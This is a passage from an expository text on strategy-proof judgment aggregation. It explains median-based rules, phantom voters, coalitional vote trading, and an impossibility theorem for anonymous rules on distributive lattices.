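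L and H still depend on the other people's reports, but we can apply the same step to each of those people in turn until only fixed judgment sets remain. There is one for each coalition, namely the result when its members accept everything and everyone else accepts nothing. Savaglio and Vannucci prove that the strategy-proof rules are exactly those we can build this way, by repeatedly taking medians of individual reports and fixed judgment sets. Their earlier formula, which assigns each coalition the propositions it has the power to establish, gives the same rules.

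For three people with reports A, B and C, majority voting sets the fixed judgment to ∅ for coalitions with fewer than two members and to the whole agenda for the rest. The nested medians then reduce to the median of B∩C, A and B∪C. If B and C agree on a proposition, the group follows them, and otherwise it follows A.

#### Fixed judgments as extra votes

Kim Border and James Jordan called such fixed judgments *phantom voters*, because they enter the median like ballots that never change. They are easiest to picture when the rule is anonymous. Suppose again that three board members judge whether a project will cost more than one, two and three million pounds. Add two phantoms and take a majority of the five ballots:

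| What the phantoms accept | Real votes needed for "over one" | "Over two" | "Over three" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept nothing | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| One accepts nothing, the other everything | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Both accept everything | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both accept only "over one" | 1 | 3 | 3 |

In general, n people and n − 1 phantoms can reproduce any quota rule that respects single-premise implications. A proposition that k phantoms accept needs n − k real votes. Since the phantoms' judgments are order filters, a proposition never needs more votes than one that implies it, as closure requires. For example, if the phantoms on the bridge panel accept {c} and {c, d}, then c needs one inspector's vote, d needs two, and a and b need all three. However, n − 1 phantoms cannot reproduce a rule that treats people differently, which may need a separate fixed judgment for every coalition.

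In 1980 Hervé Moulin proved that when the options lie on a line, such as tax rates or locations along a road, the strategy-proof rules are medians of the voters' choices and a set of fixed options. This result covers the board's agenda, because its judgment sets form a chain. Savaglio and Vannucci extend the result from chains to all bounded distributive lattices. They could not simply reuse Moulin's proof, because it requires a majority at or to each side of the median, a condition that fails on agendas like the bridge's.

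The published version, *Strategy-proof aggregation rules and single peakedness in bounded distributive lattices* (Savaglio and Vannucci 2019), proves the characterisation for any *rich* set of single-peaked preferences. *Symmetric Consequence Relations and Strategy-Proof Judgment Aggregation* (Vannucci 2017) calls a set of preferences rich if, for any favourite A and any other set B, it includes a preference under which the sets at least as good as B are exactly those between A and B. One such preference is enough to show that a rule violating the betweenness requirement can be manipulated, so a theorem about strategy-proofness does not need every single-peaked preference to be possible.

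### Why groups can still manipulate

A strategy-proof rule protects against people who act alone, but several people may still gain by misreporting together. Suppose three voters must judge two unrelated propositions, p and q. The first voter's judgment set is {p}, the second's is {q} and the third's is ∅. Majority voting gives ∅. Let their preferences be:

- First voter: {p} is best, {p, q} is second, and ∅ and {q} tie for last.
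- Second voter: {q} is best, {p, q} is second, and ∅ and {p} tie for last.
- Third voter: ∅ is best, and the other three sets tie.

All three preferences satisfy the compromise condition. The third voter reports truthfully, and the others can each report either their own judgment set or {p, q}:

| First voter reports | Second voter reports | Result | First voter's view | Second voter's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
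| {p} | {q} | ∅ | tied last | tied last |
| {p, q} | {q} | {q} | tied last | best |
| {p} | {p, q} | {p} | best | tied last |
| {p, q} | {p, q} | {p, q} | second | second |

Neither voter gains by misreporting alone, but if both report {p, q}, each gets their second choice instead of one of their worst. In effect they trade votes, each supporting a proposition they reject in return for the other's support for the one they accept.

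The trade is fragile because once the first voter has reported {p, q}, the second does best by breaking the deal and reporting {q}. Every such deal has this weakness under a strategy-proof rule, since a voter never does worse by reporting truthfully, whatever the rest of the group does. Under the closeness condition, the two voters face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each is better off breaking the deal whatever the other does, but both are better off if both keep it. They therefore need some way to hold each other to the deal, which a secret ballot makes harder.

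In Savaglio and Vannucci's version, a five-member committee sets the requirements for a senior corporate post. Two want strict formal qualifications, two want high seniority, and the fifth wants neither. If everyone votes truthfully, majority voting imposes neither requirement, but the first four can impose both by voting for both.

With three unrelated propositions, even the whole group can gain by misreporting. Suppose three councillors each want a different one of three projects and care more about getting it than about stopping the other two. If they vote truthfully, each project loses two to one. Each councillor would rather have all three projects than none, so they all gain if everyone votes for every project.

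On a chain, a group of voters cannot manipulate the median to the benefit of every member. Suppose some members of the cost board want to raise the median estimate. The median rises only if at least one member whose true estimate is at or below it reports a higher figure. The old median lies between her true estimate and the new result, so she does not prefer the new result. In fact, every rule on a chain that is strategy-proof for individuals is also *coalitionally strategy-proof*, meaning that no set of people can all gain by misreporting together. Savaglio and Vannucci prove that chains are the only bounded distributive lattices where this equivalence holds both for the lattice and for all its sublattices. The equivalence therefore fails whenever an agenda has two propositions, neither of which implies the other.

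#### The impossibility for anonymous rules

Replacing majority voting with another anonymous rule does not solve the problem. Savaglio and Vannucci's theorem applies to three or more voters and a lattice with at least two atoms, which are the elements directly above the bottom. For order filters, this means that the agenda has two propositions, p and q, that each imply nothing else on it, like c and d on the bridge agenda. No rule can then satisfy all of these conditions:

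- It is anonymous.
- Each of ∅, {p}, {q} and {p, q} is the result of some profile in which everyone reports one of these four sets.
- If everyone reports one of these four sets, exchanging {p} and {q} in the reports exchanges them in the result too.
- It is coalitionally strategy-proof for all profiles of preferences that satisfy the compromise condition, or for all profiles that satisfy the closeness condition.

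The argument is simple for an even number of voters. A coalitionally strategy-proof rule is also strategy-proof for individuals, so with anonymity it must decide p and q by thresholds, and by the third condition the thresholds are equal. Suppose half the voters hold {p} and the other half {q}. If half the votes are enough to accept a proposition, the result is {p, q}, and when everyone's second choice is ∅, they all gain by reporting ∅. If half are not enough, the result is ∅, and when everyone's second choice is {p, q}, they all gain by reporting {p, q}. An odd number of voters requires only small changes to the profile.

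A dictatorship avoids the problem but is not anonymous. Voting only on p and never accepting q also avoids it, but rules out the outcomes {q} and {p, q}. Vote trading itself does not require two atoms. The agenda {p, q, p-or-q} has only one atom, since p and q both imply p-or-q. But if all three voters accept p-or-q, the first two can make the same trade as before.

The problem also affects methods that do not look like votes on propositions. Under *majority judgment*, which Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proposed, each voter grades every candidate, and each candidate receives the median grade. The grades for one candidate form a chain, but those for several candidates together do not. Vannucci (2016), in *Majority Judgment and Strategy-Proofness*, shows that the method is strategy-proof for individuals but not for groups.

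#### When propositions exclude each other

An exclusion can make vote trading impossible. If p and q exclude each other, {p, q} is no longer admissible, and the remaining sets lie on a line in the order {p}, ∅, {q}. The first two voters then have nothing to trade. Vladimir Danilov proved in 1994 that individual and coalitional strategy-proofness also coincide when the options form a tree, a branching network without loops.

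Other exclusions may leave only a median semilattice. Savaglio and Vannucci (2022) study the upside-down version of this structure, in which any two elements have a join but not necessarily a meet. They again find that strategy-proofness is equivalent to independence and monotonicity together. Bonifacio and Massó (2019), in *On Strategy-Proofness and Semilattice Single-Peakedness*, consider a weaker form of single-peakedness. A set of preferences must satisfy it for there to be an anonymous, strategy-proof rule that respects unanimity and uses only the voters' favourites. The rules that meet these conditions depend closely on the semilattice's join, so unlike majority voting on a distributive lattice, they do not treat the two directions of the order alike.
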